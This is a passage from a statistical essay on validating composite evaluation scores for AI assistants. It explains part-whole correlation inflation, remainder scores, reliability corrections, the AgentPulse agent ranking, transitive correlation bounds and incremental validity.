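The remainder score for a component is the composite recomputed without that component. For helpfulness, it combines accuracy, safety and speed, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0 when the components are uncorrelated, and 0.25 / √0.17, or about 0.61, when every pair of components has a correlation of 0.5.

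| Correlation between every pair of components | Composite with helpfulness | Remainder score with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

As the remainder correlation rises from zero to very strong, the part-whole correlation rises only from 0.86 to 0.97. A developer who sees a part-whole correlation of 0.9 therefore learns little about whether the other components correlate with the ratings.

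The part-whole correlation can also have a floor. When the weighted component varies more than the remainder score does,

lowest possible r = √(1 − variance of the remainder / variance of the weighted component)

For versions A to E, the remainder's variance is 24 per cent of the variance of weighted helpfulness, so the lowest possible correlation is √0.76, or 0.87. The developer could have shuffled the leftover points among the versions in any order, and the composite would still have exceeded the pass mark of 0.8.

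This can be misleading. When version E is dropped, the remainder score for versions A to D correlates with helpfulness at −0.71, so the more helpful versions tend to do worse on everything else combined. The composite still correlates with helpfulness at 0.83.

### Equal weights and groups of components

For n uncorrelated components with equal weights, the formula simplifies to

part-whole r = 1 / √n

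This gives 0.50 for four components (the number in the developer's composite), 0.33 for nine and 0.10 for a hundred. Wherry and Gaylord (1943), in *The Concept of Test and Item Reliability in Relation to Factor Pattern*, derived the same limit for the questions in a test. They used it to explain a fault in a published reliability formula that relied on the correlation between each question and the total. For a test of three unrelated questions, the formula gave 0.58, or 1 / √3, when it should have given 0. According to *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for the test-analysis software Lertap, the inflation is minimal in long tests but can be noticeable in tests with about 30 questions or fewer.

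The inflation is larger for a group of components than for a single one. Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, shows that if k of n unrelated questions form a subscale, its expected correlation with the total is √(k / n). In a simulation of 5,000 people answering 12 unrelated questions, three four-question subscales had correlations of 0.57 to 0.59 with the total, although their correlations with one another were within 0.01 of zero. Evans notes that researchers routinely correct for overlap when they study single questions but not subscales, and can't find a good reason for the difference. A composite that averages 12 measurements, four of them related to helpfulness, would have the same problem.

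For example, *Development and validation of Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory* (2018), a medical education paper, reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 between the inventory's three subscales and the total score, and of 0.63 to 0.69 between the subscales. When three equally variable subscales share any correlation between −0.33 and 1, including zero, they correlate more strongly with their total than with one another. The researchers nevertheless took this pattern as a sign that the subscales shared a construct. Given the correlations between the subscales, the formula predicts an average correlation of 0.88 with the total, which is what the researchers found (author's own calculation).

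The subscales do have something in common. With the overlap removed, each would still correlate about 0.70 to 0.75 with the sum of the other two (author's own calculation, assuming equal spread). But the researchers found a correlation of 0.03 between the total and the total on another critical-thinking inventory.

A component's correlation with a composite also depends on how many similar components the composite contains. In the chatbot survey scores that Tang and Shang published, length has a stated weight of 0.20 and emotion has 0.35. If all four components had equal spread, length would still correlate more strongly with the composite than emotion would (0.87 against 0.84), because length is closely related to both self-disclosure and emotion. If each component were instead correlated with the rest of the composite, the figures would be 0.78 for length and 0.59 for emotion (author's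 own calculations). Someone who saw only the part-whole correlations might conclude that length and emotion mattered about equally.

### Leaving the component out

The remainder score is the simplest remedy, and a reviewer can often calculate its correlation without the raw data. If r is the published part-whole correlation, S the composite's standard deviation, s the component's and w the stated weight,

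remainder r = (r × S − w × s) / √(S² + w² × s² − 2 × r × w × S × s)

Shimizu's *Item Analysis Using the Correlations between Items and Latent Variable* (2011) credits the psychologist Guilford with a 1953 formula for correlating one item with the sum of the others. For versions A to E, r × S and w × s are both 7.07, so the corrected correlation is 0. According to the glossary entry *Corrected item-total correlations (CITCs)* (2021), the main advantage of the correction is that, in a large sample, the corrected correlation is zero when the component is unrelated to the others.

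The composite may still be worth using even if the remainder correlation is 0. The developer intends to use the full composite, and the remainder score leaves out half of its stated weight. If the helpfulness ratings measure usefulness very well, the full composite may be a reasonable measure too. But the developer can't cite the 0.90 as evidence for the other three components. The components of a formative composite are meant to measure different things, so no one should expect its remainder correlation to be high.

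Five versions are also too few to establish that the true remainder correlation is near zero. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88 (author's own calculation).

Removing a component from the formula may not remove all of the overlap. Suppose one LLM judge scores each response for both accuracy and helpfulness, and a confident tone wrongly raises both scores. Removing helpfulness from the composite still leaves part of that error in the accuracy score. A reviewer therefore has to check where each component's data came from as well as what the formula contains.

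### Measuring the component again

The developer could keep the full composite and collect new helpfulness ratings, using different raters and different conversations. The random errors in the new ratings would then be unrelated to those in the composite. If the old and new ratings are equally reliable, the expected correlation is

r with new ratings = (reliability × wᵢ + Σ wⱼrᵢⱼ) / SD of the composite

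If the components are uncorrelated and the reliability is 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.58, or 0.69, compared with 0.86 for the original ratings.

According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), measurement error limits the correlation between two independent measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If only the helpfulness ratings contain error, the composite's reliability here is 0.85 and the limit is √(0.8 × 0.85), or about 0.82. The part-whole correlation of 0.86 can exceed this limit because the same random errors appear in both the ratings and the composite.

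New ratings solve only the problem of shared random error, which may already be very small when each version's average is based on hundreds of conversations. At a reliability of 0.98, the expected correlation with new ratings is 0.84, almost as high as with the old ones. Helpfulness still makes up half of the composite, so the composite will correlate with any repeat of the same helpfulness measurement. New ratings of the same kind can't establish whether a correlation with rated helpfulness implies anything about usefulness.

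### Correcting for shared error

Psychologists have also developed corrections that estimate the effect of independent measurement without new data. Cureton published one in 1966, and Bashaw and Anderson published a correction for "replicated error" in 1967. R Documentation's *scoreOverlap*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, describes a similar method that replaces the variance of a shared item with an estimate of its true variance. In the part-whole formula, this means multiplying the component's own weight by an estimate of its reliability, as in the formula for new ratings.

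The result depends on how the analyst estimates that reliability. The function's default is the average correlation between the items, and its alternative is based on how well the other items predict the one in question. Both make sense for a questionnaire in which every item measures the same belief, but much less sense for a formative composite. Hired raters may agree closely about helpfulness even if helpfulness has nothing to do with speed. Wherry and Gaylord made the general point in 1943 that a test made of perfectly reliable items is perfectly reliable, even if the items are unrelated to one another.

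The table applies each remedy to the running example, assuming that the true reliability of the helpfulness ratings is 0.8 (author's own calculations).

| Method | All pairs correlate 0 | All pairs correlate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Remainder score | 0 | 0.61 |
| New ratings | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Correction using the average correlation | 0 | 0.61 |
| Correction using the true reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 |

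The two corrections differ by 0.69 in the first column because one treats all variation in helpfulness as error. A developer who wants to use a correction should estimate reliability directly by having a second set of raters score a sample of the same responses.

Even specialists often make mistakes when correcting these correlations. *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error* (2008) reports that researchers who compared short versions of psychological tests with the full versions had misapplied a standard formula from 1967, which made the corrected correlations too low. They should have based the correction on data from the separate subtests. According to R Documentation, the method can correct correlations but not raw scores, so it doesn't give the developer an improved composite to publish.

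### AgentPulse

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) presents a composite score for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. It scores 50 agents on four components, based mostly on public data from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.

| Component | Stated weight | What goes into it |
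|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.35 | Average of an agent's published results on up to five benchmarks |
| Adoption | 0.25 | GitHub stars, package downloads and VS Code installs |
| Sentiment | 0.20 | How positively people write about the agent online |
| Ecosystem | 0.20 | Number of contributors, share of reported issues closed, time since the last update and VS Code rating |

Gao and colleagues gave benchmarks the largest weight because completing tasks is the most direct sign that an agent does what its makers claim. They describe the weights as a principled starting point rather than the result of optimisation.

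Across all 50 agents, benchmarks have rank correlations of 0.05 with adoption, 0.27 with sentiment and 0.37 with ecosystem. If the four components had equal variance, benchmarks would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the composite under the part-whole formula (author's calculation, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones).

But Gao and colleagues found almost no relation between the composite and results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems reported on GitHub. They calculated the Spearman correlation for the 11 agents with published results, then repeated the calculation with components removed from the composite and the remaining weights scaled up to sum to 1.

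| Components in the score | Correlation with SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.03 |
| Without benchmarks | −0.33 |
| Without adoption | 0.57 |
| Without sentiment | 0.42 |
| Without ecosystem | 0.10 |
| Benchmarks alone | 0.95 |

The 0.95 correlation is itself part-whole, because the benchmark component is an average that includes SWE-bench. It is therefore very weak evidence that the component measures capability. The 0.03 correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 agents. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.62 (author's own calculation).

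### How the largest weight can cancel out

The part-whole formula shows how the component with the largest weight can have no correlation with the composite. The numerator is the component's own weight plus the weighted sum of its correlations with the other components. Benchmarks have a weight of 0.35, and the other three components have a combined weight of 0.65. If all four varied equally, an average correlation of −0.54 with the others would cancel the 0.35. Negative correlations can never fully cancel the weight of a standardised component that has more than half of the total.

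In the row without benchmarks, the remainder score's correlation with SWE-bench is only −0.33. Unequal spread must explain the rest of why the total score's correlation with SWE-bench is so close to zero. The weighted benchmark scores would have to vary only about a third as much as the remainder score (author's own calculation, treating SWE-bench as the whole benchmark component and rank correlations as ordinary ones). The effective weight of benchmarks among these 11 agents would then be close to zero.

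OpenAI's Codex and Cline, an open-source coding agent, illustrate the cancellation. Codex fixed 69.1 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and Cline fixed 38.0 per cent, but Cline has the higher composite score. The author calculated the ecosystem scores and the last column of the table from the published composites.

| Component | Codex | Cline | Codex's lead after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.796 | 0.565 | 0.081 |
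| Adoption | 0.000 | 0.553 | −0.138 |
| Sentiment | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.007 |
| Ecosystem | 0.349 | 0.700 | −0.070 |
| Composite | 0.464 | 0.585 | −0.121 |

Gao and colleagues gave Codex an adoption score of zero because they could find no public repository, package or extension to count, so the score doesn't mean that nobody uses it. They scored other closed products the same way. They acknowledge that part of the difference between their ranking and the benchmark ranking comes from what they could observe and not from the agents' quality.

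However, the researchers don't treat missing data consistently. An agent without published benchmarks gets a neutral 0.5 for that component, but Codex didn't get 0.5 for its missing adoption data. If it had, its composite would have been 0.589, slightly higher than Cline's (author's own calculation). The order of these two agents therefore depends on how the researchers handled missing data.

Gao and colleagues attribute the cancellation to adoption and ecosystem, but their results point to sentiment at least as much. Removing sentiment raises the correlation from 0.03 to 0.42, while removing ecosystem raises it only to 0.10. With so few agents, one or two unusual cases could account for the difference.

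### A test on 35 agents without the overlap

Gao and colleagues base their main claim of validity on a different test. For the 35 agents with public GitHub repositories, they calculated a smaller composite from benchmarks and sentiment, rescaling the two weights to 0.64 and 0.36 to keep their ratio. They left out adoption and ecosystem because both contain data from GitHub. They compared the smaller composite with three signs of popularity.

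| Sign of popularity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 0.52 |
| Questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers | 0.49 |
| VS Code installs | 0.44 |

This is a much better test than a part-whole correlation because it could have failed. Benchmarks and sentiment combined correlated 0.52 with stars, compared with 0.40 for benchmarks alone and 0.31 for sentiment alone. The 95 per cent interval for the combined correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.73 (author's own calculation), and the correlation stayed within 0.05 of its original value whichever agent the researchers dropped. Gao and colleagues put less weight on the result for VS Code installs because 24 of the 35 agents had none.

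The separation isn't quite complete, because the sentiment component uses posts from Stack Overflow and GitHub's discussion pages, and these two sites also supply the main popularity counts. The overlap is probably small, since Stack Overflow posts make up about 4 per cent of the texts and GitHub posts about 2 per cent (author's own calculation), and the researchers scored the posts' tone, not their number. The number of Stack Overflow questions is also one of the 18 signals that AgentPulse collects, although it doesn't appear in the published formulas.

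The choice of agents matters more. Sentiment correlates positively with stars among the 35 agents but negatively (−0.29) with adoption among all 50. The correlation with adoption was weakly positive in an earlier list of 36 agents, and adding 14 agents reversed it. Gao and colleagues suggest that widely used tools attract more criticism, but say that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result and that the sign may change again.

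Even if the 0.52 result holds up, it applies to a score with only 55 per cent of the full composite's stated weight. Gao and colleagues say they haven't shown that the full composite predicts anything beyond its own GitHub data. They suggest testing it against a survey of developers' preferences, which would be independent of all 18 signals. The *AgentPulse* data release includes the agents' scores and the code for the test, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with different agents or different rules for missing data.

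### Stable rankings and changing weights

Gao and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on the weights. When they raised or lowered one weight by 10 percentage points and adjusted the others in proportion, no agent moved by more than one place. When they changed two weights by 5 points each, no agent moved by more than two places and no score changed by more than 0.025. They also resampled the online posts 1,000 times, and the median score of every agent in the top 20 stayed within 0.018 of its original value.

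Some of these results don't match the published scores. The paper reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its rank when the weight of adoption rises by 10 points. But the four component scores imply that Cline would overtake it, by 0.581 to 0.571, and that this would happen once adoption's weight passed 0.31. If the weights of adoption and ecosystem each rose by 5 points, Codex's score would fall by about 0.054, more than twice the reported maximum (author's own calculations). A reviewer should rerun the sensitivity tests before relying on them.

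Stability under small changes isn't evidence of validity. The ablation is more informative, because removing adoption raises the correlation with SWE-bench from 0.03 to 0.57. Someone choosing an agent to fix bugs could reasonably want different weights from someone choosing a well-supported tool for a team, and Gao and colleagues let users set their own.

### Whether popularity is evidence of usefulness

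The test on 35 agents supports a claim about usefulness only if popular agents tend to be useful. This is plausible because developers can try several agents and keep the one that helps them most, and installing a tool takes more commitment than answering a survey. But Gao and colleagues note that adoption also depends on price, documentation and how well a tool fits with other software.

GitHub stars are a particularly indirect measure. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes them as similar to likes, but some programmers use them to bookmark projects they may never install. Project owners also work hard to attract stars because they make a project more visible. The study added stars to projects to test whether apparent popularity would increase downloads, and its subtitle calls the result a "(non)-impact". This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that stars don't simply create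 the use they are supposed to reflect, but it doesn't show that a project with many stars is useful.

Stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes people faking them to promote new products, improve their CVs or spread malware. It also cites earlier research in which stars did not correlate highly with downloads and installations, and did not predict a project's importance or whether it would last. If stars are only loosely related to use, a correlation of 0.52 with stars is weak evidence about use and even weaker evidence about usefulness.

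Stack Overflow questions are ambiguous for a different reason. Gao and colleagues treat them as a sign of friction because people ask questions when they run into problems, but a widely used agent will also attract many questions.

Use and approval can move in opposite directions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which covers a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that adoption of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, the share who used or planned to use the tools rose from 76 to 84 per cent in a year, while the share who trusted their accuracy fell from 43 to 33 per cent. These figures describe AI tools as a whole, so they don't show that the most popular agent is the least trusted. Developers may find a tool useful without trusting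 it if checking its work takes less time than doing the work themselves.

Gao and colleagues say it would count against their approach if a study found that benchmark scores alone correlated above 0.9 with the tools developers choose, or if the 35-agent result failed to replicate on a new set of agents. Both tests are worth running, but they use choice or popularity as the criterion, not perceived usefulness.

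## What agreement with one component implies about usefulness

Suppose the developer deals with the overlap by collecting new helpfulness ratings, and the composite correlates 0.9 with them too. Suppose also that rated helpfulness correlates 0.6 with perceived usefulness. These two results don't establish that the composite tracks usefulness, because in general two positive correlations don't guarantee that the third is strong, or even positive.

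### The range of the third correlation

Let r₁ be the correlation between the composite and helpfulness, r₂ the correlation between helpfulness and usefulness, and r₃ the unknown correlation between the composite and usefulness. Then

lowest and highest possible r₃ = r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the square root is 0.35, so r₃ can be anything from 0.19 to 0.89. With 0.86 and 0.5, the range is −0.01 to 0.87, so the composite may be uncorrelated with usefulness.

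*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the formula by splitting each score into a part that helpfulness predicts and a leftover part that it doesn't. With every score standardised,

composite = r₁ × helpfulness + √(1 − r₁²) × leftover of the composite

usefulness = r₂ × helpfulness + √(1 − r₂²) × leftover of usefulness

Neither leftover correlates with helpfulness, so multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

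r₃ = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) × correlation between the leftovers

The leftovers can have any correlation from −1 to 1, and these extremes produce the two ends of the range.

An invented example illustrates the extremes. Usefulness and response length are unrelated across a set of assistants, but raters like long responses, so their helpfulness ratings equal 0.6 × usefulness + 0.8 × length. Two developers build composite scores that agree equally well with these ratings.

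| | Correlation with helpfulness ratings | Correlation with usefulness | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First composite | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Second composite | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The second composite is almost purely a measure of length, and the correlation with helpfulness ratings gives no hint of it.

If r₁ and r₂ are both positive, r₃ must be positive when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 meet this condition because their squares add up to 1.17, but 0.86 and 0.5 do not quite meet it, at 0.99. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71. Knowing only that r₃ is above zero is of little use, though. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) gives the conditions that guarantee a particular level. If the composite correlates 0.9 with helpfulness, helpfulness must correlate at least 0.83 with usefulness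 for the developer to be sure that the composite correlates at least 0.5 with usefulness (author's own calculation).

Even nearly identical scores can differ in how well they predict an outcome. JLLJ, a statistics blogger, reproduces calculations from McCornack's 1956 criticism of studies comparing ways to weight test items. If two scores correlate at 0.98 and one correlates at 0.3 with a criterion, the other's correlation with that criterion can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.48. So if a developer changes a composite's weights and the new version correlates at 0.98 with the old one, that doesn't show that the two predict usefulness equally well.

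Extreme values are unusual. According to *When is correlation transitive*, the average over all possible cases is the product of the first two correlations, here 0.54, so that is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only those two. Someone who also knows that both the raters and the composite reward long responses should guess lower.

The range also assumes that all the correlations describe the same assistants. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 across a subset of 188 mostly well-known ones. A developer therefore can't safely combine r₁ from five in-house versions with r₂ from a published study of other companies' assistants. The 0.90 for versions A to E is also uncertain because the sample is small. If the true value were 0.5, which is well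 inside the confidence interval, the range for r₃ would be −0.39 to 0.99.

### Checking the range against real ratings

We can compare this range with the correlation of 0.80 that Gan and colleagues measured between the composite and users' ratings of effectiveness in their voice assistant study. Participants also rated the quality of each assistant's responses, defined as accuracy, safety, relevance and helpfulness, which is close to rated helpfulness.

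Across the seven assistants, the composite correlates 0.87 with response quality, and response quality correlates 0.99 with effectiveness. By the formula, the correlation between the composite and effectiveness must then lie between 0.78 and 0.94. The measured correlation is 0.80, which is near the bottom of that range and below 0.86, the product of the first two correlations (author's own calculations from the published averages).

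After accounting for response quality, the correlation between composite scores and perceived effectiveness is −0.76. Among assistants with equally good responses, those with higher composite scores tended to seem less effective. GPT-4o mini, for example, ranked second on effectiveness but fifth on the composite. With only seven assistants, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.97 to 0.15, so the negative correlation could be due to chance. The 0.99 correlation between response quality and effectiveness may also be too high, because each participant gave both ratings after the same conversation, and a good or bad overall impression would affect both.

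### What the ratings leave out and what they let in

Industrial psychologists distinguish two main faults in the measures, or criteria, they use to judge job performance. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a criterion is deficient when it omits relevant elements and contaminated when it includes extraneous ones. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates both faults with grades from US military training. Because these grades come mostly from written tests, they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does (contamination) and leave out the handling of equipment (deficiency).

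Helpfulness ratings have the same weaknesses. A rater who reads a single response can't tell whether the assistant will remember the user's project next week, so the ratings are deficient if users care about that. If the rater scores a response higher for its confident tone, the ratings are contaminated.

Deficiency is hard to detect from inside an evaluation, because nobody rates what the evaluation omits. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested personalised research assistants with real users and found that those users valued qualities the researchers' offline tests had missed. When the researchers then checked whether four LLM judges could have predicted users' satisfaction on those qualities, the judges did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even though they had examples and could see the same material as the users. Awan and colleagues suggest that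 once assistants are capable enough, interface, content policy and price may matter more to users than small gains on tests. Their survey can't prove this, but ratings of individual responses would miss all three factors.

Contamination varies from one judge to another. Older automatic essay graders sometimes gave higher marks to essays padded with repeated text. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a grader based on language models on short written answers and found that duplicating large passages lowered scores on average. The grader also penalised off-topic answers heavily. A developer should therefore test a judge for a particular kind of contamination before assuming it is present.

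The harm from these faults depends on the composite. The National Research Council, following a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor, says contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the score being tested. In the length example, the second composite agreed with the ratings because both rewarded length. If the composite had ignored length, the raters' bias would have lowered its correlation with their ratings and made it look worse than it was.

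A deficiency in the ratings is most serious when the composite measures something they omit. Suppose hired raters read finished transcripts, in which a slow assistant looks the same as a fast one. Users have to wait for the slow one, so including speed may bring the composite closer to perceived usefulness while lowering its correlation with the ratings. In that case, a developer who tried to maximise the correlation would remove speed and make the composite a worse measure of perceived usefulness.

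### When the composite nearly equals one component

A very high correlation with helpfulness raises an awkward question, since the developer could save money by publishing the helpfulness ratings alone. The formula for r₃ shows how little room is left for anything else. If a quality is unrelated to helpfulness, a composite that correlates 0.9 with helpfulness can correlate at most 0.44 with that quality. Sha and Zhao prove a related limit for a composite that has to represent two components equally well:

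highest possible value of the weaker correlation = √((1 + r) / 2)

Here r is the correlation between the two components. Unrelated components have a limit of 0.71, so no composite can correlate 0.9 with both.

Sha and Zhao also measured how much separate information the scores on a leaderboard contain. Their statistic, effective dimensionality, is

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in which models differ. Six unrelated scores with equal variance would give 6, and six copies of one score would give 1. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, had an ED of 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.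 A component can therefore be almost redundant across the whole list and still decide which model comes first.

Redundancy between components can be beneficial. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which includes a study of 17 benchmarks, notes that overlapping tests can reduce random variation and cover a field more thoroughly. For example, if two equally good measures of one quality each have a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.75. A component also isn't valuable just because it differs from the others. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that some benchmarks were hard to predict from the others, but acknowledges that noise could be part of the reason. The developer needs data on usefulness to find out whether a component adds information about it.

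### Testing what the other components add

Incremental validity is how much a measure improves the prediction of a criterion when added to the information already available. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use should improve on predictions from information that is easy to obtain. In one of their examples, tests of general mental ability correlated 0.51 with job performance. Adding samples of applicants' work raised the correlation to 0.63.

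For the composite, the added contribution beyond helpfulness is

incremental r = (r₃ − r₁r₂) / √(1 − r₁²)

If r₁ is 0.9 and r₂ is 0.6, a composite that correlates 0.54 with usefulness adds nothing to the helpfulness ratings. If it correlates 0.70 instead, the incremental r is 0.37, and the two together predict usefulness with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for helpfulness alone.

A regression with more predictors always fits its own data at least as well, so the developer should judge the improvement on assistants that the regression hasn't seen. In an invented example, the developer has usefulness ratings from users of 40 earlier versions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The developer fits one formula with helpfulness alone and another that also uses the remainder score for accuracy, safety and speed, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

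prediction from helpfulness = 28 + 0.6 × helpfulness

prediction from both = −5 + 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × remainder score

The developer then freezes both formulas and applies them to six new versions.

| Version | Helpfulness | Remainder score | Users' rating of usefulness | Predicted from helpfulness | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 70 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
| G | 60 | 86 | 69 | 64 | 68 |
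| H | 70 | 74 | 65 | 70 | 67 |
| I | 70 | 88 | 71 | 70 | 74 |
| J | 80 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 73 |
| K | 80 | 90 | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Predictions from helpfulness alone miss by 3.0 points on average, and predictions from both miss by 1.7. Always guessing 70, the average of the earlier versions, would miss by 4.7. The other components seem to improve the predictions overall, although they make the one for version I worse.

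Six versions are too few to be sure of the 1.3-point improvement, whose 95 per cent interval runs from −0.9 to 3.6. If the pattern continued, it would take about 13 versions to exclude zero. The new versions should also differ from the old ones about as much as future releases will. If version F is a lightly edited copy of one of the 40, predicting its rating is too easy, so holding out whole families of related versions is safer.

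This test shows whether the other components help, but not whether the developer's weights are right. In the second formula, the regression gave helpfulness and the remainder score equal weights, as the developer's composite does. If it had given the remainder score a much smaller weight, the other components might still have been useful, but the developer's composite would have given them too much weight.

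*Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) applies the same logic to search engines. The researchers first predicted users' satisfaction from behaviour alone, then added measures based on judgements of the documents users had clicked. Human annotators' judgements of relevance to the query improved the predictions, a language model's relevance judgements improved them more, and its judgements of usefulness improved them most. Agreement between the judgements wouldn't have shown which kind helped predict satisfaction.

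### When noise looks like new information

Incremental tests can mislead if the first measure is noisy. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In 120 days of simulated data, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales falsely appeared to add information about deaths 92 per cent of the time.

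If each version's helpfulness rating in the developer's test came from only a few conversations, accuracy might improve the predictions just by providing a second, less noisy measure of the same quality. Hunsley and Meyer point out that someone who only wants better predictions may welcome this. But the improvement wouldn't show that accuracy captures a part of usefulness that helpfulness misses.

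Larger samples make the problem worse, because small false contributions are more likely to reach statistical significance. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 3,000 observations and a reliability of 0.8, which researchers usually consider acceptable, the false positive rate was 16 per cent instead of the intended 5. At a reliability of 0.4 it was 48 per cent. A developer who analyses thousands of single conversations, each with one noisy rating, is therefore at more risk than one who analyses 40 versions with hundreds of ratings each. The developer can reduce the risk by averaging more ratings or by using a structural equation model, which accounts for each measure's reliability.

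### What a component correlation is good for

The original 0.90 still shows how much information about the helpfulness ratings the composite retains. Someone who saw only the composite scores for versions A to E could estimate each version's helpfulness with a typical error of about 6 points, compared with 14 if they guessed the average every time. This is useful to a customer who cares mainly about rated helpfulness but has access only to the composite.

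A component correlation can also expose a coding error that could go unnoticed in a table of plausible-looking totals. The developer can use the part-whole formula to calculate what the correlation should be, then compare it with the one in the released scores. If a programmer had typed 0.05 instead of 0.5 as the weight for helpfulness, the correlation for versions A to E would be 0.20. If the script had reversed the helpfulness scale, it would be −0.90.

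The National Research Council made a similar check on a practical test for US Marine riflemen. Live firing had the largest weight of any single task, a quarter of the total score, and the highest correlation with the total, 0.66. Among the basic infantry tasks, land navigation had one of the two largest weights and the most reliable scores, and correlated 0.64 with the total. Throwing hand grenades had one of the smallest weights and correlated only 0.13. The council concluded that the correlations fit the tasks' weights and reliabilities. This was evidence that the total combined the tasks as its designers intended. The council used other measures to judge whether the total reflected performance on the job.

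Part-whole correlations are also useful when a developer wants to replace a long test with a short one. Gan and colleagues spent about 1,520 hours of processor time and $2,400 running their full set of test items. They found that scores on 200 well-chosen items correlated 0.98 with the full composite on models that had played no part in choosing the items. The overlap between the two tests is harmless here because the claim is only that the short one reproduces the long one. The short test's correlation with satisfaction has to be measured separately. The full test correlated about 0.85 with satisfaction, which would allow anything from 0.72 to 0.94 for the short test (author's own calculation, assuming that the 0.98 and 0.85 apply to the same models). Gan and colleagues measured it directly and also got about 0.85.

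Agreement with one component may even be enough if that component is a validated measure of the target. Suppose the developer replaced the hired raters' scores with a usefulness questionnaire that correlated 0.95 with how useful users believe the assistant is after months of use. If a composite correlated 0.9 with the questionnaire, its correlation with those beliefs would have to be between 0.72 and 0.99. The questionnaire alone might still be the better score, and only a direct comparison would show whether the composite improves on it.

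Medical researchers set a stricter standard for surrogate endpoints, such as a blood test that stands in for survival in a clinical trial. According to *Qualitative evaluation of associations* (2014), a criterion that Prentice proposed in 1989 is meant to ensure that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate also has no effect on the real outcome. For the developer, any change that left the helpfulness ratings the same would also have to leave usefulness the same. Ratings from transcripts would fail this test if users found a faster version of the assistant more useful, because the raters couldn't see the difference in speed.

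## Ruling out other things the score might measure

Suppose the composite correlates 0.85 with an outside criterion across 30 assistants, and the two share no components. The correlation could arise because the composite measures usefulness, but at least four other things could also produce it.

- General ability. More capable models do better on most tests, and users tend to prefer them. That alone could produce a correlation, as model size could have done for the four Llama 2 models.
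- An overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A user who enjoys a conversation may give high marks for usefulness, accuracy and speed alike. If some of those marks go into the composite and others into the criterion, the same impression raises both.
- Length and style. The composite and the criterion may both reward long, confident or neatly formatted responses.
- A shared LLM judge. If one model scores accuracy for the composite and also predicts users' satisfaction for the criterion, its tastes affect both, including any preference for its own responses, as UXBench found with GPT-5.2.

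### Two qualities, each measured in two ways

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test score as a mixture of the quality being tested and the method of testing it. To separate the two, a researcher must measure at least two qualities with at least two methods. The correlations between the resulting measures make up the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

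In this invented matrix, users and an LLM judge each rate many assistants for helpfulness and accuracy. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Users: helpfulness | Users: accuracy | Judge: helpfulness | Judge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users: helpfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Users: accuracy | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge: helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | (0.90) |

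Campbell and Fiske's four checks apply as follows:

1. Two methods of measuring the same quality should correlate well above zero. Users and the judge correlate at 0.45 on each quality, which is a reasonable start.
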